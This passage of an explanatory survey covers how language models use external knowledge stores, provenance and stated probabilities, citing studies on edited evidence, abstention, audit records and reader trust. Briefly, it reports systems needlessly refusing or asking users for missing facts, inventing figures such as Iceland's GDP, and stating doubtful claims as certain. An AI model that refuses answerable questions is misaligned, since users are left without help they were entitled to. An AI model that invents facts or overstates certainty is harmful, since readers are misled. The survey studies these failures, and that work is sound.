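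| Delete the row | The store lists no film for Pitt | *Mr and Mrs Smith* |
| Lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.1 | *Mr and Mrs Smith*, but this is doubtful | *Mr and Mrs Smith*, worded as before |

The test needs a control, because models can word their answers differently each time. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports that when a small Llama model was given 147 pairs of identical prompts, the two answers matched word for word in only 88.4% of pairs. The tester also has to change every row that supports the old answer, and the lineage shows which rows those are. If the store lists the credit twice and the tester deletes one copy, an unchanged answer is correct.

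Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, ran such a test on small models that they had trained on text with search queries and results inserted throughout. For comparison, they trained ordinary models with about the same amount of computing. They took 1,000 facts from the training text and had another model edit the evidence, for example to give Albert Einstein's year of birth as 1889 instead of 1879. They then measured

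log P(original value) − log P(false value).

Suppose a model with no evidence gives 1879 a probability of 0.6 and 1889 a probability of 0.02. The difference in log probability is log 30, or 3.4. If the edited evidence changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5, the difference becomes −1.6, which is negative because the model now gives the false year the higher probability. The measure also detects shifts too small to change the final answer.

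Both edited evidence and evidence for the true value shifted the search-trained models further than the ordinary ones. On eight sets of questions, the search-trained models were better at giving the answer the evidence supported, especially when that answer was false. They did worse without evidence.

Training can also make a model depend on better evidence than it will get. Ponkshe and colleagues trained one version on search results that always contained the right value. It predicted new text with a perplexity of 5.0 (lower is better) when given results of that quality, but 10.1 when given the results of its own searches, almost the same as with no results. It answered 9.7% of general questions correctly, compared with 12.2% for the version trained on ordinary, imperfect results.

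### Keeping facts out of the weights

A more radical approach tries to stop the model from memorising the facts in the first place. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, introduced what researchers now call limited memory language models. Their training text contains lookups. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes

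```
Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date -> August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.
```

GPT-4o marked up a small sample of text in this way. A smaller model learned from the sample and marked up the rest of the training text, a version of Wikipedia. Together, the lookups form a store of 54.6 million facts.

Training normally adjusts a model to give each word of the text a higher probability, given the words before it. Here it minimises

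L = −∑_{t not in M} log p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the word at position t (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) and M is the set of positions inside the returned values. The date inside the brackets adds nothing to the sum, so the model gains nothing by memorising it. The date after the brackets does count, but the model can predict it by copying the one it has just seen. Training therefore rewards two skills: asking for the right fact and repeating what comes back. When the finished model writes a lookup, the software pauses it, searches the store, inserts the value and lets it continue.

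Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, replaced the written lookup with a vector. Their system works as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro marks the factual phrases, or fact spans, in 60,000 documents and writes a question for each one, such as "When was the Seneca Schoolhouse built?"
2. Two smaller programs learn from these examples. One marks spans in the rest of the training text, and the other writes the questions.
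3. The new model trains on the marked text, and the loss again skips the spans.
4. The finished model reads through the text once more. For each span, the store keeps the model's internal vector at the start of the span as a key, and the words of the span as the value.
5. When the model writes a marker that opens a fact, the software finds the key closest to its current vector and inserts the value. The model then continues, usually by repeating the value in its own sentence.

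For the last step to work, the vector at a marker has to represent what the model needs to find out. Training therefore also minimises

−log( e^(f·q/τ) / ∑_k e^(f·q_k/τ) ),

and a matching term with the roles of f and q exchanged. Here f is the vector at the marker, q is the vector for the question belonging to that span, and the sum runs over all the questions in the training batch. The product f·q measures similarity and is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. With τ = 0.07, a question with similarity 0.9 counts about 17 times as much as one with similarity 0.7, so the model has to separate its own question clearly from the others.

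Vector lookups can handle queries that don't fit the subject-relation-object form, and they find the right fact more often, but they are harder to check. A person can read "Napoleon, Birth Date" and see whether the model looked up the right thing. In Co-LMLM, a person can read the value and trace it to its source document but cannot read the query, so it is harder to tell a search failure from a gap in the store.

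Both systems build their store from their own training text. *KARLA* (2026) describes a design that generates training examples from an existing knowledge base. An organisation with a curated uncertain store would need a design closer to this one.

### Switching the store off

Feldman and colleagues tested how much Co-LMLM depends on its store by preventing it from writing the lookup marker. The table shows scores for their model with 360 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, and for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text:

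| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM with store | Co-LMLM without store |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

On SimpleQA's 1,000 questions, Co-LMLM gets 212 right with its store and 7 without it, so nearly all its correct answers depend on the store. The ordinary model gets only 3 right, so Co-LMLM's low score without the store doesn't show that the training removed much memory. A model this small memorises few hard facts however it is trained. The TriviaQA and PopQA results don't show that much memory was removed either, because Co-LMLM without its store scores only slightly below the ordinary model on both.

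T-REx better shows what the training removed. The ordinary model scores 46.3 on it and Co-LMLM without its store scores 27.4, so the training removed some memorized facts and probably left others. Not all of the 27.4 is recall. One T-REx item reads "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and a model with no information about Sahni might still guess the expected word, "actor". Zhao and colleagues' earlier 382-million-parameter model shows a similar pattern, scoring 58.1 on T-REx with its database and 38.5 without it. They acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

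Facts can get into the weights through gaps in the markup. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, Co-LMLM's annotation programs missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. Even at this low rate, the model would train about 26 times on a well-known fact that appears in a thousand documents, assuming the programs miss it equally often in each. Famous facts are therefore the most likely to remain in the weights, and they are also the most likely to be in the store.

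Even with the store available, the model completes some statements without looking up the answer. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer, the T-REx score rose from 47.4 to 53.0. The raw output shows where each lookup took place, which would help a reader tell copied facts from remembered ones. The researchers remove the lookups before scoring, but a product could keep them visible.

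Both teams also ran a deletion test with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They deleted the entries for 5% of the material and compared the result with a model that had never trained on that 5%. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two, and the deletion did not noticeably reduce performance on the remaining material. A rival method, which removes knowledge by retraining the model, also damaged knowledge it was meant to keep.

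This is good evidence that the deleted facts came from the store. But the authors are fictional, so they could not have appeared in any unmarked text the models were trained on. Deleting facts about a real, famous person would be a harder test. The benchmark also doesn't require a model to indicate that something is missing. A model that was never trained on an author may invent an answer, and the benchmark counts matching that model's behavior as success.

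### The nearest entry is not always the right one

Co-LMLM's lookup returns the single entry whose key is most similar to the query. Entries have no probabilities, so a value from an unreliable web page has the same form as one from a reliable source. If two entries conflict, the model receives only the closer match. In the film database example, the lookup would return Pitt's credit without its probability of 0.5.

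Co-LMLM's lookup returns nothing if no entry reaches a similarity of 0.7, and the model then continues writing as an ordinary language model would. Feldman and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model can still answer questions about facts missing from the store. But it is a serious flaw if the goal is to make missing knowledge visible, because the model falls back on memory exactly when the store has a gap.

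The earlier model has a similarity threshold of 0.6. When it writes biographies and no entry meets the threshold, the software inserts the word "unknown" and the model continues. This comes closer to showing that knowledge is missing, but Zhao and colleagues note that they never trained the model to handle the word. On T-REx, the earlier model falls back on ordinary text generation too.

Similarity also doesn't show whether an entry is true. When asked who directed *The Photo*, Co-LMLM retrieved "Philip Tannura, A.S.C.", the name of a cinematographer, and then described an American photographic magazine. The director was Hossein Shahabi. When asked for the author of *Rage*, it retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote one of at least five books with that title, but the test's expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman.

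Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers from a version of the model trained on more web text and found 45 errors. In 32, the model searched for the answer but none of the retrieved entries contained it. In 12, it never searched for the right fact. In the remaining one, it retrieved the right answer but did not state it. The model is therefore good at repeating what it finds but weak at searching. Some of the 32 errors may reflect gaps in the store, because the researchers could not always confirm that it contained the right fact.

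Forcing a lookup fixed 6 of the 12 cases in which the model had not looked for the right fact. Over all 1,399 PopQA questions, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right answers wrong. In some of those 63 cases, the model's memory was evidently more accurate than the nearest entry in the store.

### Training on text without names

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) uses no lookups during training. It replaces the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, but keeps numbers and dates. Each person has one placeholder throughout a document and a different one in other documents, so the model can learn how sentences about people work without learning much about any particular person.

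Questions go through the same process. "Are Will Smith and Jada Pinkett a couple?" might become "Are PERSON1 and PERSON2 a couple?", with the same placeholders in the retrieved text. The model answers, and software restores the names. But if Will Smith appears in the text as "Mr Smith", the two names may get different placeholders, and the model could fail to connect the question with the evidence.

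The table compares models trained on 10 billion tokens with and without names:

| Measure | Ordinary | Knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any text (LAMA, factual statements) | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Score with retrieved text (Natural Questions, from Google searches) | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Abstention with retrieved text (same questions) | 11% | 19% |
| Unsupported answers with a search tool (same questions) | 21.5% | 13.2% |
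| Expected calibration error | 0.115 | 0.083 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.179 |

The knowledgeless model abstained more often and still scored higher. This is encouraging, but the abstention rates don't distinguish questions whose evidence was missing from those whose evidence was present. The drop in unsupported answers is more direct evidence that the model relied on what it retrieved.

Cohen and colleagues also trained both kinds of model to abstain. They tested each model on half of its training questions, replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer", and trained it again. Across five model sizes, the knowledgeless models were then right on 73.6% of the questions they tried to answer, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary models.

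The calibration figures use the probability a model gives to the first token of its own answer. They suggest that a knowledgeless model's confidence is a better guide to whether it has read correctly. They don't measure whether its answer would reflect a probability supplied by a store.

The drop from 27.3% to 2.1% may overstate the loss of memory. If the test also replaced the names in its questions, no model could have answered many of them, such as "Where was PERSON1 born?", without a text, whatever its weights contained. Hiding the names is a useful barrier against recall, but it doesn't show that the weights hold nothing to recall.

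Some knowledge still leaks through. The researchers estimate from 50 documents that the program that finds names misses 10 to 13% of them. Descriptions can also identify people, as in "the 44th President of the world's most powerful country". The models are also small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and were trained on at most 20 billion tokens of text, whereas the published SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on 11 trillion. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned their models separately for each benchmark, so it isn't known whether a general assistant trained this way would work well.

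### When a model obeys too well

A developer can also leave the weights alone and instruct the model to use only the retrieved text. Fasolino tested this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt told it to answer only from the context provided and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". There were 147 runs in each condition:

| Material given to the model | Correct | Abstained |
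|---|---|---|
| No passages, with an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three passages retrieved for the question | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true passages on unrelated subjects | 0% | 100% |

When given unrelated passages, the model abstained every time, though it could have answered most of the questions from memory. Poor search results also made it abstain on some questions it could answer without passages. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without passages, but "Not enough information" with the retrieved ones.

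Fasolino calls this a drawback of retrieval, but such refusals are correct if the system is meant to answer only from its store, as with the research assistant in the previous section.

The experiment is small, with 147 runs covering only 37 different questions, all on well-known subjects. The condition without passages had to use a different instruction. Unrelated passages are also the easy case, since many models in the abstention tests described earlier answered when the passages were on the right subject but lacked the answer.

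Obedience makes an answer traceable, but it also passes on the store's errors. Fasolino altered the retrieved passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting "never". The table counts a correct answer as lost if the model no longer gave it after the change:

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating an altered detail | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
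| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Judged by the intervention test, these answers depend on the retrieved text but often don't follow it. Altering all three passages removed most of the correct answers, but only 15.2% of the answers repeated an altered detail, while many more were refusals. Of the answers that repeated an altered detail, 57.6% also included a refusal.

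The model repeated 15.2% of swapped names and the same share of changed numbers, but only 1.1% of inserted negations. The automatic check probably misses some negations, so the true figure may be higher. Even so, the result fits poorly with Fasolino's conclusion that the model follows the instruction "absolutely". A model might repeat a false city from the text but not a denial that Barack Obama was the 44th president.

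When a model repeats an error from the store, the error is at least easy to find. In an earlier run of the experiment, a model answered that, according to the context, the Eiffel Tower is in "Madrid, Germany". A reader who opens the passages will find the false location there, and whoever runs the store can correct it for every later question.

### Putting stored probabilities into words

An answer can contain the right fact from the store and still misstate how certain it is. For example, if the store gives a probability of 0.5 that Pitt acted in *Mr and Mrs Smith*, the answer "Pitt acted in *Mr and Mrs Smith*" repeats the stored fact but presents it as certain.

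Language models often change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found such changes in up to 75% of outputs, and found that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiology report said that a chronic lung disease, among other diagnoses, might explain a finding. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease outright. Repeated paraphrasing of medical text could compound the error.

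*Possible or Definite?* (2026) proposes four separate counts for clinical text: how often a model keeps the original level of uncertainty, moves towards certainty, removes the doubt entirely, or adds doubt. A store's developer could use the same counts by comparing the model's answers with the stored probabilities.

A model also needs a consistent vocabulary. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that expressed it as a probability. They then gave the phrase back in a separate query and asked for a number. The average difference between the two numbers was:

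| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable, because a language has fewer probability phrases than numbers. If a model uses k evenly spaced values, each covers a range 100/k wide, and the average distance from the middle of a range is a quarter of its width, or 25/k. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its error could not be much below 1.7. A model that always returned 50 would have an error of 25, and GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B both had larger errors than that.

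A consistent model can still mislead readers. Most of the models assigned "unlikely" a higher probability than people do, so readers may underestimate the probability a model is expressing when it uses the word.

The model's memory can also interfere. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models assign a higher number to the same phrase when it accompanies a statement they represent as true. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when the situation is severe or the user sounds anxious. The wording should stay the same in such cases because the store's evidence and probability haven't changed.

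Uncertainty can also disappear between the steps of a longer task. *LProp* (2026) points out that if one step passes on a result without its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgement as reliable. Passing on a score with the result helps, but still leaves out the alternatives. Suppose one step passes on only that Pitt's partner is Aniston, with probability 0.64. If a later step finds evidence against Aniston, it has no record that Jolie was the other candidate, with probability 0.29.

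One remedy is to standardize the words used for uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a table that matches levels of confidence to particular expressions, based on studies of how people interpret them. The model learns to use the expression that matches its own confidence. With a store, software could apply such a table without any training, or print the probability and its row beside each claim. The model would then never have to translate the probability into words, though its surrounding sentences could still contradict the stated probability.

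These studies test rewriting and vocabulary, and the probabilities in them don't come from a store. The last row of the intervention table above describes a more direct test. A tester would keep the fact the same, change its stored probability from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1, and check whether the wording changes to match. Famous facts would be the most informative to include, because the model's memory of them competes most strongly with the stored probability.

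## What an audit can check and what readers understand

"Inspectable" can mean that a person can open and read any entry in a store, or that they can find out what is wrong or missing. Every knowledge store is inspectable in the first sense, but the second does not necessarily follow.

The stores that Feldman and colleagues built for Co-LMLM are too large for a person to check in full. One holds about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and the other holds about 2.2 billion from a larger collection of web text. Someone who read one entry every ten seconds, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 330 years for the smaller store and 3,000 for the larger. Checking a random sample is quicker, but it finds only the errors in that sample. If 1% of the 240 million entries are wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten errors. The auditor could estimate the error rate from these, but wouldn't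 know where the other 2.4 million errors are. Reading entries also can't reveal a missing one unless the reader already knows what should be there.

An audit therefore needs a narrower starting point. An auditor can trace a single answer to its causes, or use software to search the whole store for particular kinds of fault.

### Tracing one wrong answer

Tracing an answer requires a record made when the system produced it, because the store may have changed since. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives an example of an answer worth tracing. Its system can answer a question, ask the user for more information or refuse. When a user asks for the GDP of Iceland, the system's knowledge graph has two relevant-looking facts, that Iceland is in the North Atlantic and that people call it the land of fire and ice. The model that plans the response treats these as enough to answer, and a second model makes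 up a figure.

A full audit record of this exchange would have seven parts:

| Part of the record | Contents in this case | Another fault this part could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "What is the GDP of Iceland?" | The question doesn't specify a year |
| Query | A search for facts about Iceland | The software looked up Ireland |
| Retrieved facts | Iceland's location and nickname | The right figure was there, but the model ignored it |
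| Probabilities | One for each of the two facts | The answer states a doubtful fact as certain |
| Provenance | The passages behind the two facts | The figure comes from a ten-year-old page |
| Lineage | Empty, as no stored fact supports a GDP figure | The answer depends on an irrelevant row |
| Answer text | An invented figure | The model miscopied a correct figure |

An auditor can find the fault only by comparing the answer with the retrieved facts. Both facts are true and could have excellent sources and probabilities near 1, but neither contains a figure, and the answer does. The auditor can spot this without knowing Iceland's GDP. To find out whether the store lacks the figure or the search missed it, the auditor has to search the whole store, in the version the system used. The record should therefore identify that version, along with the version of the model.

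### How databases keep track

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced a general way to record lineage in 2007, called provenance semirings. Each row gets a label. When a query joins rows with "and", the database multiplies their labels, and when several routes lead to the same answer, it adds them. Take the earlier question of whether Pitt and Jolie are a couple and Jolie has acted in any film. If c is the couple row, m her credit for *Mr and Mrs Smith* and s her credit for *Shark Tale*, the answer's provenance is

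c·m + c·s.

A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules, such as c·m + c·s = c·(m + s), but don't need subtraction or division. The database can compute the expression once and then use it for several purposes:

| Value for each label | Meaning of + | Meaning of × | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add | Multiply | The number of routes to the answer, here 2 |
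| Whether the row's source still stands | Or | And | Whether the answer survives the loss of a source |
| Date someone last checked the row | Later date | Earlier date | The oldest check on the most recently checked route |
| Probability of the row | Larger number | Multiply | The probability of the likeliest route, here 0.72 |

This scheme can't produce the answer's exact probability, 0.776, because c occurs in both routes. To compute it, software has to turn the expression into a suitable circuit, as described earlier, or use another method that handles shared rows. ProvSQL, an extension of the PostgreSQL database, automates much of this work. It gives each row an identifier, builds a circuit as queries run, and can compute probabilities from the circuit.

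This kind of provenance explains only answers that the store can support. For the question about the two Smiths, the expression is 0, and it would also be 0 if their film credits were missing too. Researchers call explaining an absent answer "why-not provenance". One solution is to keep a label x for the missing couple row. If a and b are the Smiths' credits for *Ali*, the expression becomes a·b·x, and an auditor can see that only one missing fact prevents a yes.

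An auditor may also want to know how much each row contributed. Deleting rows one at a time can mislead. The answer about Jolie's films needs only one of the film credits m and s, so it still follows when either is deleted, and neither seems to matter. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, handles such cases better. To compute it, the auditor adds the rows in every possible order and counts how often each row is the one that makes the answer true. The couple row does so in four of the six orders and each film credit in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

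These shares assume that all three rows are true. Averaging over the possible worlds gives 0.472 for the couple row, 0.112 for *Mr and Mrs Smith* and 0.192 for *Shark Tale*, which add up to the answer's probability of 0.776.

A row's contribution doesn't show whether it needs checking. In the original question about Pitt and Jolie acting together, all three rows are necessary, so each contributes a third of 0.28, but Pitt's credit is the most worth checking because it is the least certain. These calculations also cover only the database, so the intervention test is needed to check whether the model's text follows the rows.

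### Systems that show their gaps

When PassiveQA refuses, its software picks one of three reasons: the question is too vague, the graph has related content but no connection to the question, or the required information is absent. A language model then puts the reason into words. The distinction is useful because rewording might fix a vague question.

The explanations depend on the planning model's decisions, which are often wrong. On 5,218 test questions, every output contained a complete explanation in the required format, but the 7-billion-parameter model refused only 58.1% of the questions it should have refused. A well-formed explanation is therefore poor evidence that the decision behind it was right.

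Some of the gaps the system reports are also false. In one of Baidya's training examples, the user wants to know how an album sold, and the model learns to reply "Regarding album: could you specify sales performance?" The store lacks this fact, but the system treats it as something the user left out, so the user would have to answer their own question. In another case, the graph contained a fact that supported an answer about a contract, but the model asked for clarification because the graph also contained a placeholder for something missing from a different question. Baidya tested the system's decisions but not whether its explanations helped anyone.

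In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) look for contradictions across a whole store. Their medication-safety knowledge base starts with 28 rules and 200 facts about particular drugs. Some rules are deliberately wrong, such as the rule that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. The software applies the rules to infer another 712 statements, including that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o then gets two separate prompts about each inferred statement, one asking whether it can verify the statement and the other whether it can refute it.

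The system found 92 contradictions between the knowledge base and the model. In 25 of them, the rules implied that an opioid was not addictive, and in 11 that a beta-blocker was safe for people with asthma. In classical logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. If Valium is both addictive and not addictive, then "Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese" is true because its first half is true. But since Valium is also not addictive, the second half must be true, so the moon is made of cheese. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, which blocks this inference, so the other conclusions remain usable.

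The system also found two gaps, where the model could neither verify nor refute a statement. One concerned whether aspirin is safe for the heart. Allen and colleagues attribute this gap to real medical ambiguity, since low doses protect the heart in some people but can cause bleeding in others. So a "gap" here can mean that evidence exists but is mixed.

The check took under 13 minutes, and tracing contradictions to their rules could make repairs quick too. If one bad rule produced all 25 opioid errors, correcting it would remove them all. But the system checks the store against a language model's memory, so it would miss any error the two share. Allen and colleagues call the example deliberately artificial and leave a full error analysis to future work. They show that the software can display contradictions, but not that a pharmacist would use the display to fix the right rule.

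*NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) addresses missing information about the user. The system turns each retrieved passage into a small Prolog program, so every rule can be traced to its source. One passage covers the married couple's allowance, a British tax benefit. Under its program, a user is eligible if they or their partner were born before 6 April 1935 and they don't claim a different benefit, the marriage allowance. When a fact is missing, the system prompts the user for it. If the user can't answer, the system tries both "true" and "false". For someone who already claims the marriage allowance, the result is "no" either way, so a missing birth date doesn't matter. If the two results differ, the system replies that it needs more information.

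Gann and Gertz tested this on 8,276 questions based on British government web pages. Their system gave the right response 61.1% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the same language model using ordinary retrieval. It identified 61% of the cases where the answer depended on information the user couldn't supply, against 19% for ordinary retrieval. However, it also wrongly responded that more information was needed in 31% of the cases where the right answer was "yes".

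A reader can find translation errors in the trace only by comparing the program with the passage. In the passage about the allowance, such couples "may be able to claim", but the program makes them eligible. Few readers are likely to notice this difference in Prolog code. Another language model played the user in these tests, so they don't show whether people could follow the trace.

### Sources that nobody opens

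Experiments on readers suggest that a visible source raises trust even when it doesn't support the claim. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding references to AI-generated search results raised trust, and by just as much when the links were broken, invalid or invented.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with relevant links from a web search, links taken at random from earlier participants' questions, or no links. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant links, but more than answers with none. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one. Participants checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%),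 and a check meant moving the mouse over a link to see its address.

Even this low rate of checking can still help a knowledge store. If each reader independently has a 9.8% chance of checking, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the first 30 readers will check. If that person reports a bad source, the operator can correct the row for everyone who asks later. However, the first readers still get the wrong answer, and seeing a web address doesn't mean a reader has read the page.

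### Scores that replace checking

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing uncertainty makes people check more. In the study, 192 people each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or words shaded according to the model's uncertainty.

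Of the three, the diagram is the closest to lineage with a probability on each row, and it reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty, and they also made fewer web searches. One participant hadn't checked because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The paper also reports the diagram group's link clicks as 12% when the AI's answer was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those figures are hard to reconcile with 31.8%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

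Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4%. None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. GPT-4o mini reported the scores itself, and self-reported scores are often overconfident. Calibrated probabilities from a store might therefore do better, but the experiment gives no reason to expect readers to check the sources behind them.

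Li and Aral found that highlighting text according to the AI's confidence lowered trust, even when some of the highlighting indicated high confidence. It also led people to click less and spend less time on the results. Readers seem to have taken any mention of uncertainty as a bad sign, in which case they would trust a store less for showing the uncertainty it records.

General warnings are not much use either. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers, collected 378 ratings of advice and reports a mean trust rating of 3.94 out of 5. It concludes that people found the advice credible whichever disclaimer came with it.

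### How people take "I don't know"

A store that makes its gaps visible will often leave people dissatisfied. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 responses from an AI system. The participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

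Some refusals explained that the system had too little information or that its information conflicted. These explanations raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. A system whose store has many gaps would refuse often, so readers would welcome its explanations least, even though they would need them most. People also didn't rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused. If developers train models on user satisfaction, they will reward guessing.

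Satisfaction doesn't measure whether people make good use of a refusal. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how withholding some advice affects whether people follow the rest. Participants in a preregistered experiment made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. People who considered themselves experts followed the advice more often when the AI sometimes withheld it, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. Others tended to follow it less. The AI withheld advice at random and its advice was equally good in both groups, so the difference came from how people reacted to advice being withheld.

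Users of AVA, a research assistant for policy and development work, were similarly divided in interviews. According to *Learning from AVA* (2026), one user called "I don't know" half of the answer they were looking for, while another said they would give up and use Google.

An invented answer can hide the reader's ignorance as well as the system's. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without the AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones helped, but people with the AI still declined far less often than those without it. A reader who would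 have admitted not knowing Iceland's GDP may therefore repeat an invented figure with confidence.

### Is 0.28 too precise?

Reporting 0.28 to two digits implies that the system can distinguish it from 0.27. But 0.28 is the product of three probabilities, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and few extraction programs are accurate to within a hundredth. If each probability could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.17 (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7) to 0.43 (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9), even if the rows are independent.

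The weights that PassiveQA's graph gives to facts look like probabilities, but they don't estimate how often such facts are true. Each fact starts with a score of 0.8 or 0.7, depending on the grammar of the source sentence. PassiveQA then adds 0.20 each time the fact accompanies a question that the system should answer, and subtracts 0.10 each time it accompanies one that the system should refuse.

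None of the experiments above compared an exact figure with a rounded one or a range, so it is still untested whether readers trust a figure like 0.28 more than they should. The findings on fake references make this plausible, since an exact figure, like a reference, suggests rigour and few readers will check it.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, argue that people misread percentages, and propose labelling uncertainty as low, medium or high instead, with a reason in plain language. But their software chooses the reason from the label alone, so every answer with high uncertainty gets the same advice to consult an expert, whether a row is missing or two sources disagree. People also attach very different numbers to the same verbal expression, as Petridis and colleagues describe. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully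 Express their Uncertainty* cites research finding that words feel more natural and numbers are less ambiguous.

A range reflects rough inputs better than an exact probability does, but it needs a label explaining what it represents, because it could also reflect missing facts or an unfinished calculation. Giving a reason for the uncertainty shows readers what they could check. For the question about Pitt and Jolie, a system could write, "Probably not (roughly 20 to 40% likely). The weakest evidence is Pitt's film credit, which a cast list could confirm." The exact 0.28 would stay in the audit record because software needs it to rank answers and test calibration.

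An experiment could test whether this wording works better. A researcher could put an error in one row, show one group the bare number, another the range and a third the reason, and count how many people in each group find the faulty row.

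## Asking the model for its own probabilities instead

A store can answer only the questions that its tables can express. Adding a table of first meetings would let the film database cover the claim that the Smiths met at an audition, but it wouldn't help with the next unexpected question. A language model can put a probability on any claim. The rival view is that researchers should therefore drop the store and work on making the model's own probabilities calibrated and coherent (consistent with one another under the laws of probability).

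Asking the model directly removes several of the problems in earlier sections. Software no longer has to translate the question into a query, no search can miss a stored fact, and no stored fact competes with the model's memory. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* adds that a model can generalise to properties of the world that it has never seen, because the same language expresses them all. Stores also depend on models already, and storing a bad probability doesn't improve it. Extraction programs supply many of the probabilities in stores, and OrLog takes its probabilities straight from a language model.

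Ordinary language models don't directly provide the probability that a statement is true. As LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains, their internal probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, so a popular falsehood can get a high probability. LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit whose scientific director is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", LawZero's example answer is 0.05.

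### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design, which they call Scientist AI. Their main aim is safety, as they want a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. But the design is also a detailed alternative to a separate store. It has four parts:

1. Software converts the training text into records of two kinds. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven results count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time.
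2. The Predictor learns from these records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior and updating on every record.
3. A second program, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the records. If someone claimed X, "X is true" must be among them.
4. The Predictor gives each hidden statement a probability, and the system averages its answer over them.

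The labels keep the model from treating repetition as evidence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, while Scientist AI would learn more about the people who make it.

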